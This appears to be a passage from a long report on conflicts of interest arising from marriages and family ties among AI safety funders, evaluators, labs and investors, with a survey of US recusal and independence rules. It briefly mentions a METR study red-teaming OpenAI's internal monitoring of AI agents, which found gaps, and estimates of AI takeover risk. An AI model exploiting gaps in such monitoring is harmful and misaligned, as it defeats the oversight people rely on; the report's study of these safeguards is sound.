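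Open Philanthropy sometimes named the person responsible for a grant. Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, a database copy of a 2025 grant notice, identifies Trevor Levin as the staff member who recommended $10 million for the research organisation RAND. The ARC pages have no similar line, so they don't show whether Cotra investigated the grants.

Cotra probably did not investigate the application herself. Her job in 2022 was research and strategy, and she did not lead technical grantmaking until 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed her for its podcast. But whoever did investigate it was judging an application from a colleague's partner. Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI grants, had also shared a house with Christiano in 2017. Open Philanthropy may have handled the conflict of interest well, but it has published nothing that would let anyone check.

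Renewal would have sharpened the conflict. The second grant was due to run out around November 2024. Cotra then led the programme most likely to consider an extension, so she probably supervised the people who would have investigated it. As of July 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of grants to ARC, *Alignment Research Center*, showed no extension.

One critic of Open Philanthropy wrote in an online discussion that ARC was not getting the funder's money because of the conflict of interest created by Christiano and Cotra's relationship, then clarified that Christiano could very likely have had a grant but had been avoiding one. In another thread, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that the funder had supported ARC before and would do so again, depending partly on whether ARC could use more money. Both accounts could be true if ARC was the one holding back. However, neither organisation seems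 to have announced such a decision, and the relationship did not prevent the 2022 grants.

If ARC did turn down the money, that was a stronger remedy than recusal, because Cotra's colleagues no longer had to make any decision about her husband's organisation. But the same critic pointed out that ARC and METR had drawn a very large share of the money available from other donors, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

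### Whether Open Philanthropy funded METR

METR was separating from ARC in December 2023. Its published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative run by the conference organiser TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and several pooled funds. The list does not name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so they may still have given money. In the online discussion, the critic believed METR was mostly avoiding Open Philanthropy's money, while another commenter counted METR among the funder's main technical grantees.

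METR has not publicly given the marriage as a reason for avoiding that money. The critic attributed METR's caution to conflicts of interest in general, and METR had more than one. Karnofsky was also an unpaid adviser to METR, and his wife was president of a company whose models METR tested.

In September 2025, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million for Canary, a joint project with METR to develop better tests for dangerous AI capabilities. RAND and METR had jointly won money for the project from the Audacious Project, but Open Philanthropy's grant went to RAND alone, so METR may not have received any of it. Levin worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team. Cotra was then advising on AI strategy, and there is no sign that she took part in the decision.

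METR has become stricter about money from the labs. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and together supplied less than half its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. Barnes also sold all her shares in OpenAI, where she used to work, to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. Before she could sell, she had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of them. Daniela Amodei's pledge was not legally binding.

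Selling shares ends a financial conflict. METR has no equally simple remedy for an employee whose husband joins a lab's board.

### From METR's board to the US government

In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes a job close to METR's own work, in which he would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security, and advise on making the models safer.

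METR lists him as a former technical adviser and board member but does not say when or why he left. He most likely left because of his government job. METR belonged to the institute's consortium of outside organisations, and federal conflict-of-interest rules would have made it difficult for him to test models for the government while serving as a director of an outside tester. If he left for that reason, he sat on METR's board for only a few months after it became independent.

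His new job created a different overlap with Cotra's. Her programme funded AI safety research, and his institute could recommend methods that her grantees had developed. He also had reason to see unreleased models and test results that would have helped her decide what to fund. The institute did not need her grants, so neither spouse had to judge an application from the other. Nobody has alleged that either spouse misused their position. Neither employer appears to have explained publicly how it handled the marriage.

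Christiano kept his post at CAISI when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. His recusal there covers anything related to OpenAI, as well as evaluations of competitors' models. It is the only detailed recusal on record for either spouse.

The wider ban makes sense because CAISI's findings about an unreleased Anthropic or Google model would be valuable to an OpenAI director. It also keeps him from doing much of what NIST hired him to do. He can presumably still advise on general testing standards, but those apply to OpenAI too, and the OpenAI Foundation has not said whether they count as OpenAI-related. The recusal is known only from the Foundation's account, and CAISI, which has to enforce it, does not seem to have published a statement.

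### OpenAI's safety committee and METR's work

Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board could be powerful, because the Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, his announcement on the forum LessWrong, quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

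Other readers doubted that this power would matter much. One argued that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally, before anyone decides on a release. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* put Christiano on the boards of both the operating company and the nonprofit, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer at the company.

METR says Cotra works on threat modelling and risk assessment, focusing on the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. According to METR's *Why donate?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of a closely related danger. About six weeks after Christiano's appointment, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026).

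A report like that puts both spouses in an awkward position. Christiano's committee may have to decide whether OpenAI's managers have responded adequately to criticism from his wife's employer. If he sides with METR, the managers may suspect he is being loyal to her. METR staff who write about OpenAI's safety oversight are describing the work of a colleague's husband, and may soften their criticism or make it harsher to avoid seeming lenient.

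Anthropic, Google and other OpenAI rivals that share confidential material with METR also have good reason to ask whether any of it reaches a staff member married to an OpenAI director, even if they trust the couple.

Shared money seems to matter less here than it does for Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei. Christiano told a reader that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and holds none now. A rule about financial interests might therefore miss this conflict. Apollo Research, another evaluator, recuses staff from evaluations in which they have a financial interest (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Such a rule would give Cotra no obvious reason to step aside unless Christiano's board seat is paid.

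| Organisation | What it has published about conflicts | What it has published about this marriage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Christiano's recusals at CAISI | Nothing in its announcement |
| METR | A promise to reduce conflicts and disclose those that remain | Nothing on Cotra's staff page or its list of staff |
| CAISI | No statement found on Christiano's recusals | None found |

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) does not mention Cotra or METR either. In it, he asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard a sentence about METR would have been useful.

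No public statement shows that Cotra has recused herself from METR's work on OpenAI. The August 2026 version of her staff page predates her husband's appointment, so METR had less reason to mention the marriage there at the time. But METR has made this kind of disclosure before, even for someone less involved in its work than Cotra, who is a full member of its technical staff. Its page about Karnofsky, an unpaid adviser, discloses his marriage and the financial interests that come with it.

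METR may still have dealt with the conflict privately. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any "unmitigated conflicts" in its reports on companies. If Cotra has recused herself from OpenAI work, METR could reasonably consider her conflict mitigated and leave it out of a report. An outsider who sees no disclosure therefore cannot tell whether METR mitigated the conflict or overlooked it.

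METR could also use the internal siloing described in its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) to keep both OpenAI's papers and the secrets of OpenAI's competitors away from her.

A recusal as broad as Christiano's at CAISI would be harder to arrange for Cotra, who might have to give up a large part of her job if she stayed out of every model evaluation. METR could instead keep her out of work on OpenAI and away from other labs' confidential material, but let her do general research on how AI systems might escape human control. Christiano could leave the room when OpenAI's committee discusses METR. Neither measure would require the couple to reveal anything beyond their marriage, which is already public.

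There is some evidence that neither spouse's organisation has been lenient with the labs. METR published its October report despite the new tie, though the report covered the monitoring OpenAI had in July, before Christiano's appointment. In November, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quoted Christiano as saying of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the following year at 4%. The 4% and 10% estimates may not refer to exactly the same event, but he hadn't become more reassuring since joining the board. His public remarks don't show how he acts in committee, where his vote could delay a model.

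### Few overseers and few experts

Critics worry that a small group of people who know each other hold too many of the posts meant to keep AI companies in check. The commenter who complained in 2023 about "the Open Philanthropy network" on Anthropic's trust was referring partly to Christiano. The commenter granted that he had fewer formal links to Open Philanthropy than the other four trustees, but he was married to Cotra and had advised the funder in some capacity since 2012. Christiano then moved from Anthropic's trust to the government's testing institute to OpenAI's board in about three years.

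Overlapping membership matters even if everyone is honest, because a second check helps much less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's safety committee and METR each miss one dangerous flaw in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one flaw in 25. If they think so alike that they always miss the same flaws, the second check adds nothing, and one flaw in five gets through. Each body has other members, who may disagree with the couple. Shared training and beliefs could also cause this problem without any marriage.

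Some of the strongest criticism of Christiano's appointment was about OpenAI rather than Cotra. One former OpenAI researcher resigned in response from Constellation, a community of AI safety researchers. This critic argued that AI companies had captured much of the field and that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity. Someone else asked about the non-disparagement agreement Christiano had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which he had never discussed publicly. Christiano confirmed the agreement and explained it at length, and at least one sceptic found his explanation reasonable.

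A defender replied that it is useful for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and argue for caution there, even if they can say less in public, while others stay independent and speak freely. This seems right as a general strategy, but it depends on keeping the two groups separate. When the person inside OpenAI is married to someone who works for an outside evaluator, observers have more trouble judging how independent the evaluator is.

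The other common defence is that few people have the necessary expertise. Barnes wrote that METR has to understand the labs' increasingly complicated safety arguments, so it must hire people who might otherwise work for the labs, while the labs' pay is soaring. One commenter who thought it inaccurate to call METR independent still could not name an organisation better placed to do its job.

METR's hiring suggests that the shortage is less severe for staff posts than for boards. Someone at METR wrote in an online discussion that only about two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic disagreed, listing more than a dozen who had been around the AI safety community for years. Both can be right, because someone can spend years in that community without working full-time on technical safety. If METR can train capable people who lack that experience,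 it could also recruit more of them from outside the community.

A seat on OpenAI's safety committee is harder to fill, because members need technical judgment and enough standing to contradict the company's executives. Christiano has both led alignment research at a frontier lab and tested models for a government, which very few people have done. The shortage of qualified people is a good argument for appointing him and for METR keeping Cotra, but both organisations could publish the terms on which the two work without losing any expertise.

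## Family ties outside the Open Philanthropy circle

Karnofsky, Cotra and Christiano all worked for or advised Open Philanthropy, which for some years published its staff's relationships. Reporters have revealed most of the known ties elsewhere. Shivon Zilis had been a director of OpenAI for more than a year when the public learned that she had children with Elon Musk. She is the only person named in this paragraph who has had to answer questions in court about such a tie. The Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety work, promised $100,000 to a foundation set up by a Swedish outlet that published work by the brother of the institute's president. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund owns a large stake in Anthropic, has married the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

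### Shivon Zilis on OpenAI's board

Zilis, a venture capitalist, began advising OpenAI in 2016 and joined its board in 2020, according to Hinchliffe (2026) in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*. She also worked for Musk and was one of his close advisers when she became a director. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He left its board in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI, according to Legum (2026) in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.

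Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021. Her work for him was public knowledge, but Gold writes that she was still keeping his fatherhood secret in 2022, when she was an OpenAI director.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a fellow director, testified that he learned about the children from news reports. According to techyes' *Musk altman trial shivon zilis testimony* (2026), he then spoke to Zilis, who told him she had conceived through IVF and that her relationship with Musk was "platonic". That satisfied Brockman, her friend since 2013, and she stayed on the board. It is unclear whether any other director knew earlier, or whether the board ever formally discussed the matter.

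A friend was badly placed to assess Zilis's conflict of interest, and her answer did not settle it. Two people raising children together have a lasting stake in each other's fortunes, however they conceived the children and whether or not they are a couple. The relationship also changed, and Zilis testified that she and Musk now live together when they travel and when he is in Austin. There is no report that OpenAI's directors asked her about it again, or that she recused herself from any decision because of the children.

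In 2023, as a director of OpenAI, she voted to approve a contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company and gained greater rights to some of its intellectual property, according to Local News Matters (2026). Musk later attacked that contract in his lawsuit as a key part of OpenAI's betrayal of its charitable purpose. Her vote is only modest evidence that she acted independently of him, because he may not have told her his opinion at the time, and he did not sue until after she had left.

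The evidence about what Zilis told Musk is more troubling. OpenAI's lawyers used private messages to argue that she kept Musk informed of the company's decisions after he left its board, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Zilis said she was needed as a go-between because Musk and OpenAI's founders "were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". She had played that role since at least 2017, well before she had children with Musk.

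She once asked Musk whether to remain "close and friendly" with OpenAI or to distance herself from it. Hinchliffe does not date the message. The date matters because, if she was already a director, she was asking an outsider how to treat the organisation she was supposed to serve. Before 2020, she would have been an adviser asking her employer how to handle a delicate relationship.

### Why Zilis left, and what the trial added

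Zilis left the board in 2023, when Musk started a rival lab, xAI. She texted a friend that "when the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and will recruit from OpenAI, nothing can be done. She was "bummed" to leave because the seat had let her keep contributing while raising her children. The friend suggested that Musk put her on xAI's board instead.

She wrote the text privately at the time, so it is better evidence of her reasons than any testimony she could have given in court three years later. It does not show whether she decided to leave or OpenAI asked her to. Either way, she left because a relative had started competing with OpenAI, as Karnofsky did in 2021. She had kept her seat when news of the children broke in 2022.

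That was late to act. Musk gave up his own board seat in 2018 because he considered Tesla's AI work enough of a conflict. By that standard, a director who worked for him and had children with him had a serious conflict long before xAI existed. OpenAI could have kept her on the board and excluded her from matters involving his companies, but she would still have had to avoid sharing what she learned with him at home.

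When a lawyer asked Zilis in court whether her loyalties had been divided between Musk and OpenAI, she answered that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". She also insisted that the relationship had never influenced her judgment as a director, according to a report carried by Newswav. She may be right, but she is poorly placed to judge. Her answer about humanity also avoids the question, because a director can sincerely want what is best for humanity and still be led by her closeness to someone to believe that his plan is the way to achieve it.

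Notes that Zilis supplied from the founders' discussions of creating a for-profit arm hurt Musk's case. She appears to have been the only person taking notes, and techyes treats hers as among the most important evidence in the trial. She wrote them years before the twins were born, though, so they are weak evidence of her loyalties on the board.

In May 2026, the jury rejected Musk's suit, in which he accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission and enriching themselves (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not decide whether Zilis should have told the board about her children or recused herself. The trial is relevant here mainly because it made private messages and sworn accounts public.

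### A promise to a Swedish outlet

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with several others, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute pays for research and public outreach on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. It also grades frontier labs on safety, so it is an evaluator as well as a funder. The couple has no known family ties to any lab the institute grades. The institute's best-documented family problem involved a grant and Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro.

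In 2022 the outlet Nya Dagbladet was setting up a foundation to promote "independent journalism in Sweden". Expo, a Swedish organisation that investigates racism and the far right, describes the outlet as pro-Nazi. Nya Dagbladet has published attacks on the accepted history of the Holocaust and the racist theory that immigrants are deliberately replacing Europeans. Tegmark signed a letter promising the foundation $100,000 once it had registered. The outlet had set aside only about $9,500 for the foundation, and its editor cited the promised grant to persuade a sceptical county official that the foundation was viable.

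The Future of Life Institute never funded the Swedish proposal. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process: staff receive a proposal, vet it, decide that they intend to fund it, tell the applicant, investigate further, send a binding contract and pay. The institute told the applicant in August 2022 that it intended to fund the proposal. It rejected the proposal in November, during the further investigation, after finding among other things that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart.

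Expo first contacted Tegmark in mid-December, a month after the institute says it rejected the grant. He replied that the institute had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". Expo then showed him the letter with his signature, and he stopped answering. His mother had died on the day the reporters first wrote to him. The institute later called the letter a non-binding expression of intent. Critics online pointed out that the letter described the grant as approved, promised to transfer the money promptly after registration, and did not mention further checks.

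The rejection date comes from the institute's own statement and a letter from its lawyers. The date is plausible because Tegmark's first reply already denied that there was any grant, but no document from November has become public.

### What the institute said about Tegmark's brother

Shapiro had written for Nya Dagbladet repeatedly over several years, and the site carried episodes of his podcast, on which Tegmark had been a guest. Expo could find no connection between Tegmark and the outlet other than his brother.

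The institute denied the charge of nepotism. It said Shapiro had written for free, never expected payment, earned no advertising money from his podcast and would have received nothing from the grant. Tegmark wrote in an online comment that his brother "never worked there". According to the institute, Shapiro was shocked by the revelations about the outlet and planned to have nothing more to do with it.

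If these statements are accurate, they rule out a financial motive but not the possibility that family trust played a part. People tend to trust an organisation that a sibling has dealt with for years, and may check it less carefully. The institute said it had at first thought Nya Dagbladet was a right-of-centre paper critical of the establishment. Nobody has shown that Tegmark relied on his brother for that impression. Shapiro declined to comment when Expo asked whether he had been involved in contacts between the outlet and the institute.

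The institute might have considered the proposal even without the family connection. It works to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and it noted that Nya Dagbladet was one of the few Swedish papers to oppose stationing nuclear weapons in the country. It had also funded many media projects before. It would still have needed to read the paper before considering the proposal.

Tegmark was the institute's president and one of three people on its grants team. He signed the letter, so he did not recuse himself from the early stages. The institute's statement does not mention whether he told the other two about his brother or took part in the November decision. Chita-Tegmark does not appear in the published accounts of the grant, so there is no basis for saying she was involved.

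The institute promised to use more internal and sometimes external review, and to collect more information about unfamiliar applicants and their staff first. With these checks it should identify an extremist applicant sooner, but it would find a family tie only if someone thought to ask about it. The institute did not announce a rule requiring its decision-makers to declare relatives or step aside.

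### An investor married to Anthropic's chief of staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on the growth of AI. His wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Dario Amodei. Aschenbrenner doesn't lead a safety funder, lab or evaluator, but his fund has a large financial interest in a lab.

They met at the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had also invested $500 million in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…* (Goldman, 2025) reported that a spokesperson for the hedge fund had confirmed the engagement. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the wedding would take place at the start of August 2026. By November, Fortune was calling Balwit's mother his mother-in-law.

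When Aschenbrenner launched the fund in 2024, it was meant to invest in listed companies rather than private ones. It later held a stake in Anthropic, which was then private. The purchase date is not public, so it is unclear whether the couple were engaged by then, or whether either of them had told Anthropic or the fund's investors about the relationship.

In July 2026 the fund lost an estimated $30 billion and, urgently needing cash, tried to sell $3.5 billion of its Anthropic shares. Because any transfer needed Anthropic's approval, the fund could not hold an open auction and approached only firms that already owned Anthropic stock. It offered them a 20% discount and 12 hours to decide, according to Dina (2026), in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*. Despite that headline, the sale seems to have failed. Roytburg reported that the deal fell apart, and Lutz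 (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, wrote in November that the investor had kept the stake.

The attempted sale is the clearest case where the relationship could have mattered. If the fund had found a buyer, it would have needed consent from Anthropic, where Aschenbrenner's fiancée, Balwit, worked directly for the chief executive. No source suggests that she was involved, and her job does not obviously include approving share transfers. Neither the fund nor Anthropic responded to Fortune's request for comment, and neither appears to have announced a recusal.

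Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Aschenbrenner still bets on the company in his latest letter to investors, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). The letter also lists a new chief compliance officer among the year's recruits. Compliance officers normally handle this kind of conflict, but there is no evidence that the fund hired one because of the marriage. None of these reports accuses the couple of sharing confidential information.

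### Who could decide, who knew and what changed

| Tie | Power over a relevant decision | Who knew before it was public | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zilis and Musk | One vote on OpenAI's board, with a director's access to information | Brockman did not; other directors' knowledge is unclear | She stayed on the board until Musk started xAI |
| Tegmark and Shapiro | Tegmark signed the promise and sat on the three-person grants team | The brothers; colleagues' knowledge is unclear | Promises of better vetting, with no announced rule on relatives |
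| Aschenbrenner and Balwit | He ran the fund; she had no known say over its shares | Unclear for Anthropic and for the fund's investors | No announced change |

Tegmark had the most direct power over the decision, though the sum was small and his brother reportedly stood to gain nothing. Zilis had only one of several votes, but OpenAI was a leading AI lab, and her access to its plans probably mattered more than her vote. Aschenbrenner's case involves by far the most money, but it also has the least evidence that either spouse faced a decision at work that posed a conflict of interest.

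None of them lost a position because of publicity alone. OpenAI's president accepted a private assurance, and the institute improved its checks on applicants but left its president's role unchanged. These are weak responses to a conflict of interest, but they don't show that the two organisations handled relatives worse than Open Philanthropy, which has not announced a recusal by Karnofsky from its grant to OpenAI either.

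Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's engagement itself, in its write-up of the OpenAI grant, whereas reporters were the first to reveal Zilis's children and the link between Tegmark's brother and the Swedish outlet. The hedge fund's spokesperson confirmed Aschenbrenner's engagement, but for an article about him, more than a year after the fund launched.

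## How law, auditing and research funding treat spouses and siblings

American law has no single rule on relatives. If Holden Karnofsky had been a federal official while his wife owned shares in Anthropic, he would have needed a written waiver to take part in awarding the company a contract. A medical researcher whose spouse owned the same shares would have had to report them to her university, which could have let her continue her research under supervision. Few of these rules bind AI safety funders or evaluators, but they all address the same kind of conflict of interest.

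### Federal officials

Two rules cover employees of the executive branch, including the staff of CAISI, the government's AI tester. One is a section of the United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), which makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract, application, investigation or other particular matter if he knows that he, his spouse or his minor child has a financial interest in it. The law does not list brothers or sisters. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if a colleague signs the decision.

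The official can ask for a waiver. He must fully disclose the interest, and the person responsible for his appointment must decide beforehand in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect his work. The agency must give a copy of the waiver to anyone who asks, though it may black out some details.

The same law treats an organisation's interests as the official's own if he is one of its directors. This affects Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Decisions about OpenAI are likely to affect the Foundation's finances, so criminal law probably already required at least part of his announced recusal. The law may also explain why he stays out of tests of OpenAI's competitors.

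The other rule concerns impartiality and covers more than money. It appears in *Personal and business relationships* (2025), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of US agencies. An employee works through it in three steps:

1. Does the matter involve specific parties? A contract or a product test does. Drafting a law that covers all employers does not.
2. Does the matter affect the finances of someone in the employee's household, or is someone close to the employee a party to it or representing one? The people who count include household members, relatives with whom the employee has a close relationship, and the employer of a spouse, parent or child.
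3. Would a reasonable person who knew the facts question the employee's impartiality? If so, the employee stays out unless the agency authorises her to take part.

An official might therefore have to step aside if a sibling came to negotiate for a company, but not simply because the sibling worked there.

Two of the rule's examples concern government testers. In one, a Defense Department employee tests aircraft electronics, and his adult child takes a job in the manufacturer's human resources department. He can reasonably continue testing because the child's work has nothing to do with the product. In the other, the head of an office testing a jet engine is a lifelong friend of the executive promoting it. Although the friend is not a relative, the office head could reasonably conclude that she should stop taking part in the testing.

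An agency deciding whether to authorise an employee to take part can weigh how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee has and how hard it would be to reassign the work. In the rule's example, a tax official is near the end of a long audit when his child joins the company under audit. The agency might let him finish, because nobody else knows the case as well and other officials will review the result. The rule explicitly excludes the employee's reputation for honesty from consideration, although that is the defence people most often offer for a respected colleague.

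The impartiality rule also covers Christiano's dealings with METR, because METR employs his wife, Ajeya Cotra. The recusal announced by the OpenAI Foundation does not mention METR, though he may have made a separate arrangement with CAISI. Federal employees generally don't have to put a recusal in writing, so an outsider may find no record of one.

### Auditors of listed companies

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires those auditors to be independent. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) changed the rules on relatives' investments and jobs. The current test, Rule 2-01 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), uses two definitions of family.

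The narrower definition, which includes a spouse or equivalent partner and dependents, applies to most investments. An auditor who is a "covered person" is not independent if any of them directly owns even one share in the client. Covered persons include everyone on the audit team, anyone who consults with the team on technical questions, and every manager above it, up to the firm's chief executive.

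The wider definition adds parents, grown children and siblings, and applies mainly to jobs. An auditor is not independent if his sister keeps the client's books or holds a post with influence over its financial statements, such as director, president or chief executive. He is also not independent if she controls the client or has declared a stake of more than 5% in it, but her smaller investments do not affect his independence.

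The firm must keep the person out of the covered group, end the relative's interest or turn down the client. Disclosure alone is not enough. However, someone who inherits shares unexpectedly has 30 days to sell them after learning of them and gaining the right to sell.

Even when a relationship falls outside these definitions, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that the auditor could judge impartially. SEC staff say in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* that a close personal relationship with someone at the client can be enough to raise that doubt, and cite two cases the SEC brought against the accounting firm Ernst & Young in 2016.

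### Medical researchers and grant reviewers

Universities that take money from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), must follow a milder rule. Researchers have to tell their institution about significant financial interests related to their work, including those of a spouse or dependent child but not those of a sibling. For a company not listed on a stock exchange, the Code of Federal Regulations treats any shares as significant. For a listed company, the threshold is $5,000 in shares and pay combined.

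Researchers report these interests when they apply, update their reports every year and report new interests within 30 days. Marriage is listed as one way of acquiring an interest. Open Philanthropy's procedure allowed more delay.

An official at the institution decides whether the interest could significantly affect the research. If so, the institution must write a plan before it spends the grant money. The plan can require the researcher to disclose the conflict when she publishes or to sell the shares. It can also appoint an independent monitor or take her off part of the project. If the researcher failed to disclose the interest in time, the institution must go back and check the research for bias.

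The Code of Federal Regulations defines a close relative as a parent, spouse, domestic partner, son or daughter, and the NIH applies that definition to grant reviewers from outside government. Under the same regulations, a reviewer has a real conflict of interest if a close relative has a financial "or other interest" in the application that is likely to bias the review. Because the rule includes "other" interests, it can cover a husband's career as well as his shares.

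The rule also covers professional associates, so it can disqualify a reviewer from judging a colleague's application, but it does not list siblings. A reviewer with a conflict usually withdraws from that one application, which disrupts the review little because the other reviewers can still judge it. Members of the NIH's advisory councils, who review applications at a later stage, fall under the rules for federal officials instead, according to *Conflict of interest*.

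### Private foundations

A private foundation usually gets its money from one donor or family, and Congress worried that such donors would use the foundation's money for themselves. The law therefore bans most dealings between a foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. Insiders include major donors, directors, officers and any employee with authority over the transaction. Under the United States Code, their spouses, parents, grandparents, children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren also count, but their siblings do not. A company is also an insider if such people together hold more than 35% of its votes.

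In the invented case of Mara and Tom, Tom's model-testing firm asks Mara's foundation for $400,000. Tom owns 25% of the firm, which is below the 35% line, though the tax authorities could still ask whether the grant was really for his benefit. If he owned 40%, the firm itself would be an insider and the grant would be illegal self-dealing, even if Mara recused herself from the decision. Under the United States Code, the firm would owe 10% of the grant, or $40,000, for each year or part of a year until it undid the deal. If it didn't undo the deal in time, it would owe another $800,000. Mara could owe $20,000 if she had authority over the grant and knew it was self-dealing.

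The ban is much weaker when the applicant is a charity. A grant to a public charity is not self-dealing just because one of the charity's directors also helps run the foundation, as the IRS explains in *Private foundations*. The same presumably applies if a director is married to someone at the foundation. The law lets an insider receive an "incidental or tenuous" benefit, such as public recognition, although IRS examiners are supposed to read this exception narrowly.

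Public charities have a separate rule against overpaying insiders. *Definition of disqualified person*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, counts siblings and their spouses as family for that rule. Karnofsky is therefore family to his brother-in-law Dario Amodei under this definition, but not under the one for private foundations.

### Why spouses usually count for more

The most likely reason for treating spouses differently from siblings is that adult siblings seldom share money. The law can treat a wife's shares as her husband's regardless of how well the couple get along.

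What people can be expected to know also matters. Spouses can usually find out what the other owns, but few people could list a brother's investments. A rule that punished people for a brother's investments would catch honest people who had never asked about them, which would be especially harsh in criminal law.

The SEC's auditor independence rules cover siblings' senior jobs but not their small investments, which is consistent with a sibling's job being easier to know about than their savings.

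Of these rules, the federal impartiality rule was the most likely to apply to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, because it covers members of the same household and Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei.

| Rule | Does a spouse's stake count as one's own? | Does a sibling count? | What follows | Whom it binds in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law on federal officials | Yes | No | A ban on taking part, absent a waiver or exemption | CAISI staff |
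| Federal impartiality rule | It can trigger recusal | Yes, if close, but not the sibling's employer | Recusal, unless the agency authorises participation | CAISI staff |
| SEC rule on auditors | Yes, any direct investment | Yes, for key posts, control or stakes above 5% | A ban on auditing that client | No model tester; comparison only |
| Health research rule | Yes, above low thresholds | No | Disclosure to the institution, then a plan that can include removal | Only institutions seeking or receiving Public Health Service money |
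| Private foundation rule | It counts towards the 35% test | No | A ban, with taxes and reversal of the deal | Private foundations and their insiders |
| NIH rule on grant reviewers | Yes, if likely to bias the review | No | Recusal | Only people reviewing those applications; otherwise comparison only |

### A funder's chief executive married to a lab's president

This was Karnofsky's position from 2021 to 2023. He was not a federal official or an auditor, and the health research rule covers only institutions that seek or receive Public Health Service money (*Promoting Objectivity in Research*, 2018). The self-dealing rules bind any private foundation that pays for a grant, but it is unclear whether Karnofsky, who ran the organisation that recommended the grants, counted as an insider of the foundation that paid for them.

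Even if he did, those rules would have missed most of what worried his critics. Recent reports put each founder's stake in Anthropic at about 2%, far below the 35% threshold, and the law doesn't add a brother's votes to his sister's. The ban also treats grants to charities leniently, including a grant to a nonprofit evaluator that tests Anthropic's models. The heaviest penalties for a funder therefore apply to enriching relatives, and hardly apply to decisions about who will scrutinise a relative's company.

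The standards for federal officials fit his position better. If a funder had applied them, they would have kept him out of any grant or contract with Anthropic, and out of a grant to test Anthropic's models if the results were likely to directly affect the company's value. The impartiality rule would still have let him advise on a law covering every AI company, and a scholarship programme for young researchers would seldom have been a problem.

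Audit rules would have been much stricter, because a firm's chief executive is always a covered person and cannot solve the problem by handing the client to a colleague. A firm led by the husband of a client's president could not audit that client at all. A complete ban would be excessive for a funder, which does not certify anyone's safety, especially once Alexander Berger was available to take over the relevant grants.

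### An evaluator's staff member married to a lab's director

Cotra works at METR while Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR is a private nonprofit, so the rules for officials and auditors do not apply to it, and the health research rule would apply only if it sought or received Public Health Service money.

Christiano holds no OpenAI shares, so the health research rule would probably apply to this couple only if the Foundation pays him more than a token fee. The criminal law on federal officials treats the interests of an organisation an official serves as her own, but not those of an organisation her husband serves.

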